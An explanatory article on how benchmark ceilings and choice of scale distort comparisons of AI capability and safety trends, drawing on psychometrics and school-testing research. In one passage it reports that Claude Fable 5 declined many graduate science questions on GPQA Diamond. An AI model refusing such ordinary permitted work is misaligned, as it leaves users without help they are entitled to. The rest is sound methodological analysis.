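# Comparing AI capability and safety trends after benchmarks saturate

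## What do benchmark scores measure, and what is saturation?

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The dataset consists of items, which are questions, tasks or prompts that are each marked separately. The metric combines the marks into a score, usually the percentage of items the model passed. Benchmarks have long guided AI research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the start of the deep learning boom to 2012, when a neural network clearly beat other programs at classifying images on the ImageNet benchmark.

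Researchers have since built benchmarks for AI safety as well as capability. Plotting both scores over time can show which rises faster, but the comparison becomes unreliable when models get nearly everything right. A score of 99% can hardly rise further, even if the model keeps improving, so the gap between the two lines then depends partly on how hard the test-makers made each test.

### Capability tests and safety tests

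A capability test checks whether a model can do something. A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). It has 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy, according to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* by Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025). A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

A safety test checks whether a model behaves acceptably. AIR-Bench 2024, for example, gives models risky requests, sorted into categories from regulations and policies, and counts refusals in the model's favour. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites AIR-Bench results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of the prompts about self-harm and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism.

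Capability and safety benchmarks differ in what counts as a better model. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than the much older GPT-2, yet a safety assessment may rate GPT-5 worse because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. The two kinds of benchmark are scored in much the same way, however. Of the 210 safety benchmarks in the same review, 166 rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures, so most safety scores have a maximum, as capability scores do.

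One score can also mix the two kinds of behaviour, because a refusal counted as a failure on a capability test might count as a success on a safety test. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing firm Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model declined to answer many of them. The score was 93.18% when Vals AI passed the declined questions to an older model, and 55.56% when refusals were counted as failures.

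People compare capability and safety trends for practical reasons. Developers publish safety scores when they release a model and, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes, present them as signs of safety progress. If capability is improving faster than safety, that is an argument for holding back a release or moving researchers and money into safety work. Some proposals to pace AI development would go further and let capability advance only as fast as the evidence of safety does.

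### From latent trait to score

Nobody can observe a model's mathematical ability directly, any more than a student's. Psychometrics, the science of mental and educational testing, treats such an ability as a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that testers infer from the responses and write as θ (theta). A standard assumption is that the chance of passing an item rises with θ along an S-shaped logistic curve:

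P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the test-taker passes the item, and e is the constant 2.718. The item's difficulty, b, is the trait level at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises around b. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example of a steep item, with a ≈ 2.45. On that item, increasing θ from b to one unit above b raises the chance of passing from 50% to 92%. On a flat item with a = 0.5, the same increase raises the chance only to 62%. The formula also works for safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) counts a safe response as a correct answer, so θ represents how safely a model tends to behave.

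On an item with a = 1 and b = 0, a model at θ = 0 passes 50% of the time, a model at θ = 2 passes 88%, and a model at θ = 4 passes 98%. The first two-unit increase in the trait adds 38 percentage points to the score, the second adds 10, and a third, to θ = 6, would add less than two. The slope of the curve is a·P·(1 − P), which is largest at P = 50% and falls towards zero as P approaches 100%. At θ = 4, the slope is about a fourteenth of its maximum.

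A benchmark score averages many such curves. If the items range widely in difficulty, the combined curve is longer and gentler, but it still flattens once θ has passed the hardest items. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the company's newer model. If the whole tier behaved like one item with a = 1, the rise from 10% to 88% would take 4.2 units of θ and the rise from 88% to 98% another 1.9. The later advance is about an eighth of the earlier one in percentage points but nearly half in units of θ. The exact ratio means little, because the scores come from different test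 runs and a real tier is not a single item, but percentage points clearly understate the later advance.

Item response theory estimates θ, a and b together from the responses of many models to many items. It can also put several tests on one scale, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) recommends because a single benchmark may miss even major differences in capability. But the simple formula above assumes that one trait determines performance on all the items. That assumption is doubtful for safety, because Desai and colleagues compared 53 models and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank them quite differently.

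### Saturation and the ceiling effect

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the strongest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU. When it was published in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Since 2024, all frontier models have scored between 88% and 93%. Lee notes that random noise could explain differences within this narrow range, and that AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

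A ceiling effect distorts statistics because scores cannot rise above a maximum while the latent trait can. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) describes a "bunching" of values near the limit, where the measure becomes insensitive to changes in the latent trait. In the paper's simulations, estimates of the difference between groups generally became more biased and less certain as the effect grew stronger.

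So saturation describes a benchmark in relation to the best current models, while the ceiling effect concerns figures calculated from the scores. Either can occur without the other. When a new model scores 95% on a large test and its predecessor scored 88%, the benchmark still separates them easily. Yet the seven-point gain understates the improvement, since on the curve above the same gain in θ would have added 22 points to a score of 50%. Conversely, the leading models may all score about 80% because they fail the same items, even though that score is well below the maximum.

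In practice, people use "saturation" more loosely. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 (at 99.9%) and the cybersecurity test ExploitBench (at 100%). When one model saturates a test in this sense, the test has little or no room left to measure improvement in that model's successors, but it may still separate the model from its rivals until they catch up.

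### Ceilings below 100%

Even a perfect model would lose marks on many benchmarks, because some questions are faulty. Truong and colleagues list ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and improper grading of responses. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced a subset of MMLU questions that annotators had checked by hand, to measure how common such errors are. Lee puts the share of faulty MMLU questions at around 6.5%, which makes it nearly impossible to score much above 93% honestly. A model at 90% can therefore improve by only about three points, rather than ten. The limit is not strict, since a model can match a wrong answer key by luck or because it saw the answers in training.

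Faults can lower a score by much more than that. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine six physics benchmarks on which leading models seemed to do badly. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The answer key gave the equal expression √6P/18, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader after the experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one. A score of 61% can therefore be much closer to the highest score achievable in practice than it appears.

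Their result for the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, is weaker evidence. The score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The audit also covered only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in earlier runs, so removing the bad ones would tend to raise its score, and any undeserved passes stayed in.

Faulty questions change how models rank on some benchmarks but not on others. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of a medical benchmark, and removing 125 suspect questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points but left their order almost unchanged. Truong and colleagues report that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, are invalid, and that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after a revision. When strong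 models score only a point or two apart, a few percent of faulty questions is enough to change their order.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks, most of which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in their own reports. It recorded 14 properties related to saturation, including each benchmark's age, size and language, and how its items were created. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but still well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

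Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation using R, the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error (the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce). The saturation index is S = e^(−R²), which approaches 1 when noise could explain the whole gap. On Math-500, a set of 500 math problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. With a standard error of 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five were 11.4 points apart and S was 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they call high, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

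The "nearly half" figure depends on how they calculate the standard error. They treat a test of n items as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. With all 500 items of Math-500, the standard error shrinks to 0.7 points and the index falls to 0.14, which counts as low on their scale, even though the gap between first and fifth place would still not be significant at the usual 95% level. When they checked their results using the full n, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% remained in the same one of five bands, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the count. The index also uses the best observed score as its ceiling, so it does not separate saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, gets 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%.

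Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the saturation index itself depends on the number of items. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues mention ARC-AGI as one that had resisted saturation, but GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that such resistance can be short-lived. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years, but this trend was not statistically significant.

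Several common safeguards against saturation made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 were private, too few to settle the matter. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice did not help, and neither did avoiding question templates. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

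Akhtar and colleagues do not regard saturation as bad in itself. Scores bunched at the top are a good sign if the test is valid and the models have mastered the task. But the scores look the same when the test has too few items, or items that are too easy, to show the remaining differences between models.

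## How does a ceiling distort the comparison of two trends?

Suppose a developer releases five generations of a model, each one unit of θ more capable than the last and half a unit safer. The developer tests every generation on one capability benchmark and one safety benchmark. For simplicity, every item on both benchmarks follows the logistic curve with a = 1 and b = 0. This invented example isolates the effect of a ceiling.

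| Generation | Capability θ | Safety θ | Gap in θ | Capability score | Safety score | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 73% | 38% | 35 points |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 95% | 62% | 33 points |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 98% | 73% | 25 points |

The gap in θ triples, assuming that a unit of capability is comparable to a unit of safety (such units are conventional). The gap in score widens until generation 3, then narrows, and ends two points from where it began. Someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that safety fell behind at first and is now catching up. Between generations 4 and 5, the safety score rises by 11 points and the capability score by 3, so safety seems to be improving nearly four times as fast, when in θ it is improving half as fast. If the latest change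 continued in a straight line, the score gap would close in a little over three more generations, by which time the gap in θ would have grown to about 4.6.

The safety score rises at a nearly constant rate, gaining 11, 12, 12 and 11 points, so the gap narrows only because the capability score flattens. A score rises at a·P·(1 − P) times the speed of the trait, and capability θ grows twice as fast as safety θ. The score gap therefore starts to close once P·(1 − P) on the capability test falls below half its value on the safety test. At generation 3 the two values are 0.105 and 0.25, so the gap is already closing when the capability score is only 88%.

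### The same models on other tests

If the same five generations take an easier safety test, with b = −3, and a harder capability test, with b = 2, the safety scores become 88, 92, 95, 97 and 98%, and the capability scores 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88%. In the last step, safety gains one point and capability gains 15. A reader would conclude that safety progress has almost stopped while capability is improving quickly. Capability θ is growing only twice as fast as safety θ, but the score gains differ by a factor of 13 before rounding. Safety θ is still rising by half a unit per generation, as before, so a developer who trusted the scores might drop a training method that was still working. This case is realistic because most models already score near the top of some safety benchmarks.

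If the developer keeps the easy safety test but goes back to the original capability test, both tests saturate. Safety leads by 38 points in generation 1 and by 19, 7 and 2 points in the next three generations. In generation 5 both scores are 98.2%, although the gap in θ is 3. One more generation would bring capability to 99.3% and safety to 98.9%. With 500 items on each test, chance typically moves a score of 98% by about 0.6 points, so this 0.4-point difference would be indistinguishable from noise.

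Each of these tests ranks the five generations correctly but distorts the distances between them, and any claim that one trend is gaining on another depends on those distances.

However, a line can flatten near the top without a ceiling effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, distinguish a ceiling effect from a performance asymptote, which is the highest level people can reach however much they practise. Safety could have such an asymptote, because a model that refuses everything it should may have nothing left to improve in that respect. Only harder items can distinguish such a model from one that would give in to a slightly cleverer request.

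### Growth estimates from censored scores

A measurement is censored when it shows only that the true value lies at or beyond some limit. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg gives the same reading for everyone heavier than that. Test scores are censored in the same way when many people get the maximum.

Wang and colleagues measured the distortion with simulated data, for which they knew the right answers. They generated scores for 200 people on five occasions, and repeated this 500 times. The average true score rose 5 points in a straight line, from 7.5 to 12.5, and people who started high grew as much as the others, on average. The researchers then replaced every score above a cap with the cap itself and fitted ordinary growth models, which treat a capped score like any other.

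| Cap | Scores at the cap on the fifth occasion | Estimated growth | Estimated correlation of starting level and growth | Samples in which a test correctly chose a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.01 | 0.00 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 18% | 4.75 | −0.24 | 34.2% |
| 14 | 29% | 4.52 | −0.41 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 43% | 4.16 | −0.60 | 0% |

With the lowest cap, the model underestimated the growth by about a sixth. It also made steady growth look as if it were slowing. It put 29% of the total gain in the first quarter of the period and 18% in the last, and a standard statistical test selected a curve over the straight line in all 500 samples. An analyst with similar AI scores could easily report that progress was slowing.

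A ceiling creates a false correlation between starting score and improvement because people who start high reach the cap early, and their scores can't show any further gains. In AI, developers with the best models would likewise seem to improve more slowly than their rivals, as if the rivals were catching up. The same flaw affects comparisons between capability and safety, where progress can seem slower on whichever test reaches its cap first.

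Caps also shrink the variance, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The cap at 13 cut the variance on the fifth occasion from 7.2 to 3.0. A correlation depends on differences between test-takers, and a cap erases the differences among the strongest. The variances and covariances that Wang and colleagues report imply that the cap lowered the correlation between people's first and fifth scores from 0.67 to 0.60. The drop is modest because more than half of the scores were still below the cap. On a benchmark where nearly every model scores between 97% and 99%, the remaining differences would be mostly noise. A weak correlation between capability scores and safety scores may therefore mean that the two traits are unrelated, or only that one of the tests is saturated.

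### The Tobit model as a repair

The economist James Tobin proposed a remedy in 1958, now known as the Tobit model. It separates the true score, y*, from the observed score, y:

y = y* if y* < c, and y = c if y* ≥ c

Here c is the ceiling. The analyst assumes that true scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then finds the values of μ and σ that make the observed scores most probable. A score y below the ceiling enters the calculation as (1/σ)·φ((y − μ)/σ), the height of the bell curve at y. A score at the ceiling, such as 13 on a test capped at 13, counts as "13 or more", so it enters as 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ), the area under the curve from c upwards. In these formulas, φ is the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point.

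On the fifth occasion in the simulation, for example, the true mean was 12.5 and the standard deviation about 2.7, so 43% of true scores lay above the cap of 13. Capping lowered the average to 11.7. The Tobit model still estimates a mean of about 12.5, because a bell curve that fits the scores below the cap and has 43% of its area above 13 must have roughly that mean.

To model growth over time, Wang and colleagues gave each person a separate starting level and growth rate. Their Tobit model recovered an average growth of 5.00 under all three caps, and its estimates of the false correlation were close to zero. Simpler repairs left a bias. Deleting everyone who had reached the cap removed the strongest people from the sample. Treating the capped scores as missing did not work either, because standard methods for missing data do not account for scores that are missing because they are high.

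They then tried the Tobit model on real data from 608 adults, who heard a list of 12 words four times and recalled as many as they could after each reading. On the fourth trial, 44% of those under 40 recalled all 12 words, compared with 16% of those aged 60 or over. The ordinary model put the average gain at 3.57 words for the youngest group, 3.87 for the middle group and 3.81 for the oldest. The Tobit estimates were 4.30, 4.25 and 3.96, which put the youngest group first. As in the five-generation example, the group nearest the ceiling had seemed to gain least. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because nobody knows the true gains. The data show that the original ranking depended on ignoring the ceiling, but they do not establish that young adults learn fastest, because the youngest group's lead over the oldest is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

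The model requires that the true scores follow the assumed distribution and that the analyst knows where the ceiling is. The simulation met both conditions by design, but neither is a safe assumption for AI benchmarks. Nobody knows exactly where a benchmark's practical ceiling lies, because some questions are faulty.

The shape of the distribution is harder still to check. Because a normal distribution is symmetrical, the Tobit model fills in the hidden upper part largely by mirroring the visible lower part. If the best models are further ahead than a normal distribution allows, the estimate will be too low. Benchmark studies often include only a few dozen models. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, or roughly one model in 40. If such models were twice as common, there would be about two in 40. No statistical test could reliably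 tell the two distributions apart with so few models, and the ceiling hides the true scores of these top models. Many models also come from the same developer and share training data and methods, so 40 models provide less information than 40 unrelated models would.

Benchmark scores often flatten gradually instead of piling up at the maximum. In the five-generation example, no score reaches 100%, so a Tobit model with c = 100 would treat every score as exact and correct nothing. The analyst could count everything above 95% as censored, but the flattening also distorts scores below 95%. Item response theory is a better fit because it models how scores flatten as ability rises.

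Comparing Tobit estimates with ordinary ones can still warn that a ceiling may be distorting the results. Wang and colleagues advise caution when the two estimates differ in some important way, or when more than 20% of test-takers reach the ceiling on any occasion.

### Ceilings and floors in school tests

Two groups can also score at opposite limits of a scale. A floor effect hides differences at the bottom just as a ceiling effect does at the top. In the 2015 round of TIMSS, an international survey of school mathematics and science, many students in Kuwait were at the floor, while students in Singapore were at the ceiling. The gap between the countries therefore looks smaller than it is, according to SCOPE's *It is time to examine low performance in learning assessments*.

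Kuwait's results also show how multiple-choice questions can disguise a floor. There, 34% of students scored zero on 12 questions that required written answers, but only 3% scored zero on 15 multiple-choice questions. If each question has four options, someone who guesses every answer has only about a 1% chance of getting all 15 wrong. After an adjustment for guessing, the achievement of around 25% of the students was probably too low to estimate from the multiple-choice part. Multiple-choice AI benchmarks have the same kind of floor, which can hide early progress as a ceiling hides late progress.

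SCOPE gives no figure for how much the gap shrinks, and the floor may have affected the published averages only slightly. In five countries, including Kuwait, fourth-grade students were randomly assigned either the regular test or an easier one, and the two groups' scores under item response theory barely differed. One reason is that TIMSS uses background information about students to predict how those with zero marks would differ. The equivalent for AI would be to estimate a saturated model's ability from its release date or training compute, but that would assume the trend the comparison is meant to measure.

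*Floor effects and the comparability of developing country student test scores* (Gustafsson, 2020) analysed TIMSS and two regional surveys, one in Latin America and one in southern and eastern Africa. Floor effects did not change the ranking of countries much, but they were large enough to undermine the monitoring of progress over time. In the five-generation example, the scores likewise put the generations in the right order but misstate the distances between them.

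Some school systems estimate a teacher's "value added", meaning how much the teacher's students improve beyond what their earlier scores would predict. Koedel and Betts (2010), in *Value Added to What?*, found that a test ceiling made little difference to these estimates over a wide range of severity, until conditions approached those of minimum-competency tests, which most students are expected to pass. A saturated benchmark is close to that extreme. Value-added estimates also compare teachers whose students took the same test, so much of the distortion is common to all of them, whereas a capability test and a safety test can have ceilings in quite different places.

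Even a small average effect can matter in individual cases. In *Descriptive Statistics for Modern Test Score Distributions*, Ho and Yu (2015) estimated the effects of schools in a large US state, using scores from over 180,000 students in each of five cohorts. They compared estimates from the published scores with estimates from the same scores respaced to fit a bell curve. The two sets correlated at 0.96 to 0.99, but in the cohort with the largest changes, a tenth of the schools moved by more than 13 percentile ranks. In that cohort, respacing also raised the correlation between students' scores in successive years from 0.64 to 0.75. Ceilings account for only part of these changes, because the respacing adjusted for every departure from a bell curve.

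Ho and Yu also examined 504 score distributions from state tests, covering more than 31 million results from 2010 and 2011. In 174 of them, the scores were simple totals of marks. These all came from fairly easy tests, on which students averaged at least 55% of the marks, and all had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Ho and Yu show that this asymmetry, called skewness, is an unreliable sign of a ceiling, though researchers often use it as one, because some distributions with almost no skewness had very few distinct scores at the top. On some tests in New York and Texas, more than 10% of students shared the highest score, so a program for the top 5% could not have selected its students from the results.

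Most of the remaining distributions used scores from item response theory, which spread out the top of the scale without making the scores more precise. In eight states, a single wrong answer could lower a perfect score by more than one standard deviation, and in three states by more than two.

The same thing happens when an analyst converts benchmark percentages back into θ. On a test of 100 items with a = 1 and b = 0, going from 50 correct answers to 51 raises the estimate of θ by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70. The most common method gives no finite estimate for a perfect score, so testers must choose a highest value by judgement or extrapolation. The last gain on a nearly saturated test can therefore depend on one question, or on where the testers set the top of the scale.

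## Can growth in capability and growth in safety be compared without a common unit?

In the five-generation example, capability grew twice as fast as safety only because one unit of capability θ counted as equal to one unit of safety θ. No test result can establish that equality. Converting percentages into θ can correct for the compression of scores near the ceiling, but it does not determine how much safety is equivalent to a given amount of capability. It also does not guarantee that equal steps in capability θ are equal improvements.

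### Ordinal and interval scales

On an interval scale, equal numerical differences stand for equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Converting to Fahrenheit changes the zero and the unit, but the two steps remain equal. An ordinal scale gives only the order. In a race, the first two runners may finish a tenth of a second apart and the third a minute later. Any transformation of an ordinal scale that preserves the order gives an equally valid scale, even if it stretches some distances and shrinks others.

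*Ordinal data* (2025) gives the example of ranking a death as worse than a heart attack. This ranking does not settle whether a death is worse than two heart attacks, or fifty, so to compare the average outcomes of two groups of patients, someone has to decide how much worse one event is than the other.

A benchmark score counts correct answers, but as a measure of mathematical ability it establishes little more than how models rank. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly is probably better at mathematics than one that answers 40, but the size of the difference depends on which questions the test-makers chose.

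Item response theory takes the difficulty of the questions into account, so θ may seem to be an interval scale. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, explain why most psychometricians disagree, using an argument that Frederic Lord, a founder of the theory, made in 1975. Suppose an analyst replaces θ with a new trait, t = e^θ. For an item with a = 1, the logistic formula then becomes

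P = t / (t + e^b)

This gives every model the same chance of passing every item as before, so no set of responses can be evidence for θ over t. In the five-generation example, capability rises from 0 to 4 in equal steps of θ. The same test results in units of t are 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6, with each step about 2.7 times as large as the last.

A minority of researchers make an exception for the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination. In this model, one more unit of θ multiplies the odds of passing any item, easy or hard, by the same factor of about 2.7. This does not establish that multiplying the odds by 2.7 always represents the same gain in mathematical ability.

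### Rescaled gaps in school tests

The economists Bond and Lang examined how much the choice of scale matters in practice. Earlier research had found that the gap in reading scores between Black and white children in the United States was modest when they started school and then widened quickly. Bond and Lang measured the gap in each grade as the difference between the two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade. They then searched for the order-preserving transformations of the scores that made the gap grow as little and as much as possible.

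The data came from two surveys. The Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (CNLSY) had about 2,800 children in each grade, and the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K) had 11,414.

| Survey and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNLSY, original | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| CNLSY, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| CNLSY, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | +0.58 |
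| ECLS-K, original | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | +0.64 |

All three scales put the scores within each survey in the same order, but in the CNLSY the gap more than doubles, nearly disappears or grows from almost nothing, depending on the scale.

The most extreme scales are rather contrived. In the CNLSY they rise in steps, with almost no difference between scores on the same step. Bond and Lang partly defend this shape because children may learn to read in steps, but they also tried a more natural rule, choosing the scales on which early scores best predicted later ones. On those scales, the CNLSY gap shrank slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19. The ECLS-K gap still grew, from 0.47 to 0.73, although all of the growth came after first grade. The extreme scales therefore exaggerate the uncertainty, but even a sensible criterion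 reversed the finding in one of the two surveys.

Ordinary, published scales can give equally contradictory results. In *Do Test Score Gaps Grow Before, During, or Between the School Years?*, von Hippel and Hamrock (2016) compared an estimate of θ with the number-right score, both official scores for the same ECLS-K children. The number-right score estimates how many questions in the whole item pool a child would have answered correctly. From the start of first grade to the end of eighth, the gaps between poor and non-poor children shrank by a quarter in both reading and mathematics on the θ scale. On the number-right scale, the mathematics gap nearly doubled and the reading gap more than tripled.

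The item pool had few easy questions and many of moderate difficulty, so the number-right score rose slowly at first and then quickly. Better-off children reached the steep part of the curve earlier and pulled away from the others on that scale. In the five-generation example, capability instead moves from the steep part of the curve to the flat part at the top.

Von Hippel and Hamrock consider the θ scores more trustworthy, but two surveys that used θ scores also disagreed. The mathematics gap between low-poverty and high-poverty schools shrank by about 15% in the ECLS-K and doubled in another large database. The second database was not nationally representative, so differences between the children in the two surveys may explain part of the disagreement.

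When the true scale is uncertain, findings about a gap at a single date are usually much more reliable than findings about how the gap changed. Nielsen (2015), in *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, put scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and supposed that the true scale differed from the published one by no more than some amount k at any point. He looked for the smallest k that could reverse each finding. No rescaling, however large, could reverse the mathematics gap between teenagers from high-income and low-income households in either 1990 or 2002. But the change in that gap between the two dates could reverse at k = 0.1, and the change in the reading gap at k = 0.04. Nielsen equates 0.04 with about 0.18 standard deviations, or two to three months of progress in primary school.

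One result was more robust, since the change in the mathematics gap between Black and white teenagers from 1990 to 2002 could not reverse direction until k reached about 0.29. But that threshold fell to 0.06 when Nielsen standardized the scores separately in each survey, as researchers often do.

A gap between two groups at one date is robust to the choice of scale when one group has a larger share of its members above every possible score. This condition, called stochastic dominance, guarantees that the group has the higher average on any scale that preserves the order of scores. A change in a gap is more sensitive to the choice of scale because the earlier and later gaps may lie in different parts of it, and stretching one part can enlarge the earlier gap without affecting the later one. Claims that AI safety is catching up or falling behind are about changes in gaps, so they share this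 sensitivity.

### Two groups on one test, one group on two tests

The comparison of capability with safety has a further problem that these studies do not have. Schools compare two groups of students on one test. Whatever scale the analyst chooses, it applies to both groups, and some measures of the gap do not depend on the scale at all. Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, use P, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other. They convert it into standard deviations with the formula

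V = √2 · Φ⁻¹(P)

Here Φ⁻¹(P) is the point on the standard normal curve with an area of P to its left. V is 0 when P is 50% and about 1 when P is 76%. Stretching the scale doesn't change which scores are higher, so P and V stay the same.

A capability–safety gap compares one group of models on two different tests. The two scores can't be ranked against each other, because scoring 90% on a mathematics test is neither more nor less than refusing 90% of dangerous requests. An analyst can also rescale either test independently. In the five-generation example, capability θ rises from 0 to 4 and safety θ from −1 to 1, so the gap triples from 1 to 3. Halving every capability value and subtracting 1 gives −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which matches the safety series exactly and makes the gap zero in every generation.

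Changing the unit and zero of an interval scale, as in a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not stretch one part of the scale relative to another. But because both can be changed freely, even two perfect interval scales would not give the gap between capability and safety a size, just as measuring a person's temperature and weight cannot show which is greater.

Standardizing puts both series in standard deviations, but this common unit isn't neutral, because it removes the difference in their rates of growth. The analyst subtracts each series' own mean and divides by its own standard deviation. Capability θ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, while safety θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Both series become −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41, so the gap is again zero in every generation. Any two series that rise in a straight line would coincide in the same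 way, because dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same slope.

Standardizing the percentage scores instead gives gaps of −0.35, 0.30, 0.40, 0.07 and −0.42. Safety now starts ahead, falls behind and finishes ahead, although the models are the same.

Education researchers usually standardize test scores separately for each grade, which can hide real growth. Nielsen (2023), in *The Variance of Achievement Increases During Childhood*, built scales from the relationship between test answers and adult outcomes. On these scales, the achievement gap between Black and white children was generally about twice as large in eighth grade as before kindergarten. When he standardized the same scores by grade, the gap showed no clear trend, because the spread of achievement had also grown.

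### Opposite directions and unequal rates

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. "Capability rose faster than safety" describes an interaction, since the effect of a new model generation on scores depends on whether the test measures capability or safety. Psychologists have long argued over such results. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, held that researchers who find an interaction in response probabilities must specify how those probabilities map onto the underlying quantity before drawing conclusions. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, call some interactions removable, meaning they appear or disappear depending on the choice of scale.

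Rescaling a test's scores can remove a difference in growth rates, as the rescaled capability series shows. But if safety fell while capability rose, no order-preserving transformation of either test can turn the fall into a rise. Some claims lie between these extremes because they need an interval scale for each test but no common unit.

| Claim | What the claim requires |
|---|---|
| Safety fell while capability rose | The correct order on each test |
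| Safety is improving more slowly than it used to | An interval scale for safety |
| Capability growth sped up while safety growth slowed | An interval scale for each test |
| Safety is improving more slowly than capability | A common unit |
| Capability is ahead of safety | A common unit and a common zero |

For averages over many models, the claim in the top row holds only if the later models have lower safety scores and higher capability scores, each throughout the distribution (stochastic dominance). Otherwise, using another scale might reverse the change in one of the averages. Nielsen's 2015 paper states a matching condition for school gaps. A gap has unambiguously narrowed only if the higher group declined and the lower group improved, each throughout its distribution.

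The order must also be real, since half-point changes on saturated tests may be noise.

Plotting the models' safety scores against their capability scores requires only that we can rank the models on each. If the points follow a single rising curve, one underlying trait might account for both scores. Rescaling an axis can change the curve's shape, but the curve will still rise. If some models are clearly more capable than others and clearly less safe, no single trait that raises both scores can explain the results.

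### Does AI capability have a good y-axis?

The problem of distance also affects charts of capability alone. Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores can rank models loosely but cannot show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. On FrontierMath's original set of 300 problems, a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 newly solved problems. The score would rise by the same amount whether mathematical progress had accelerated or the model had acquired one skill that unlocked 60 similar problems.

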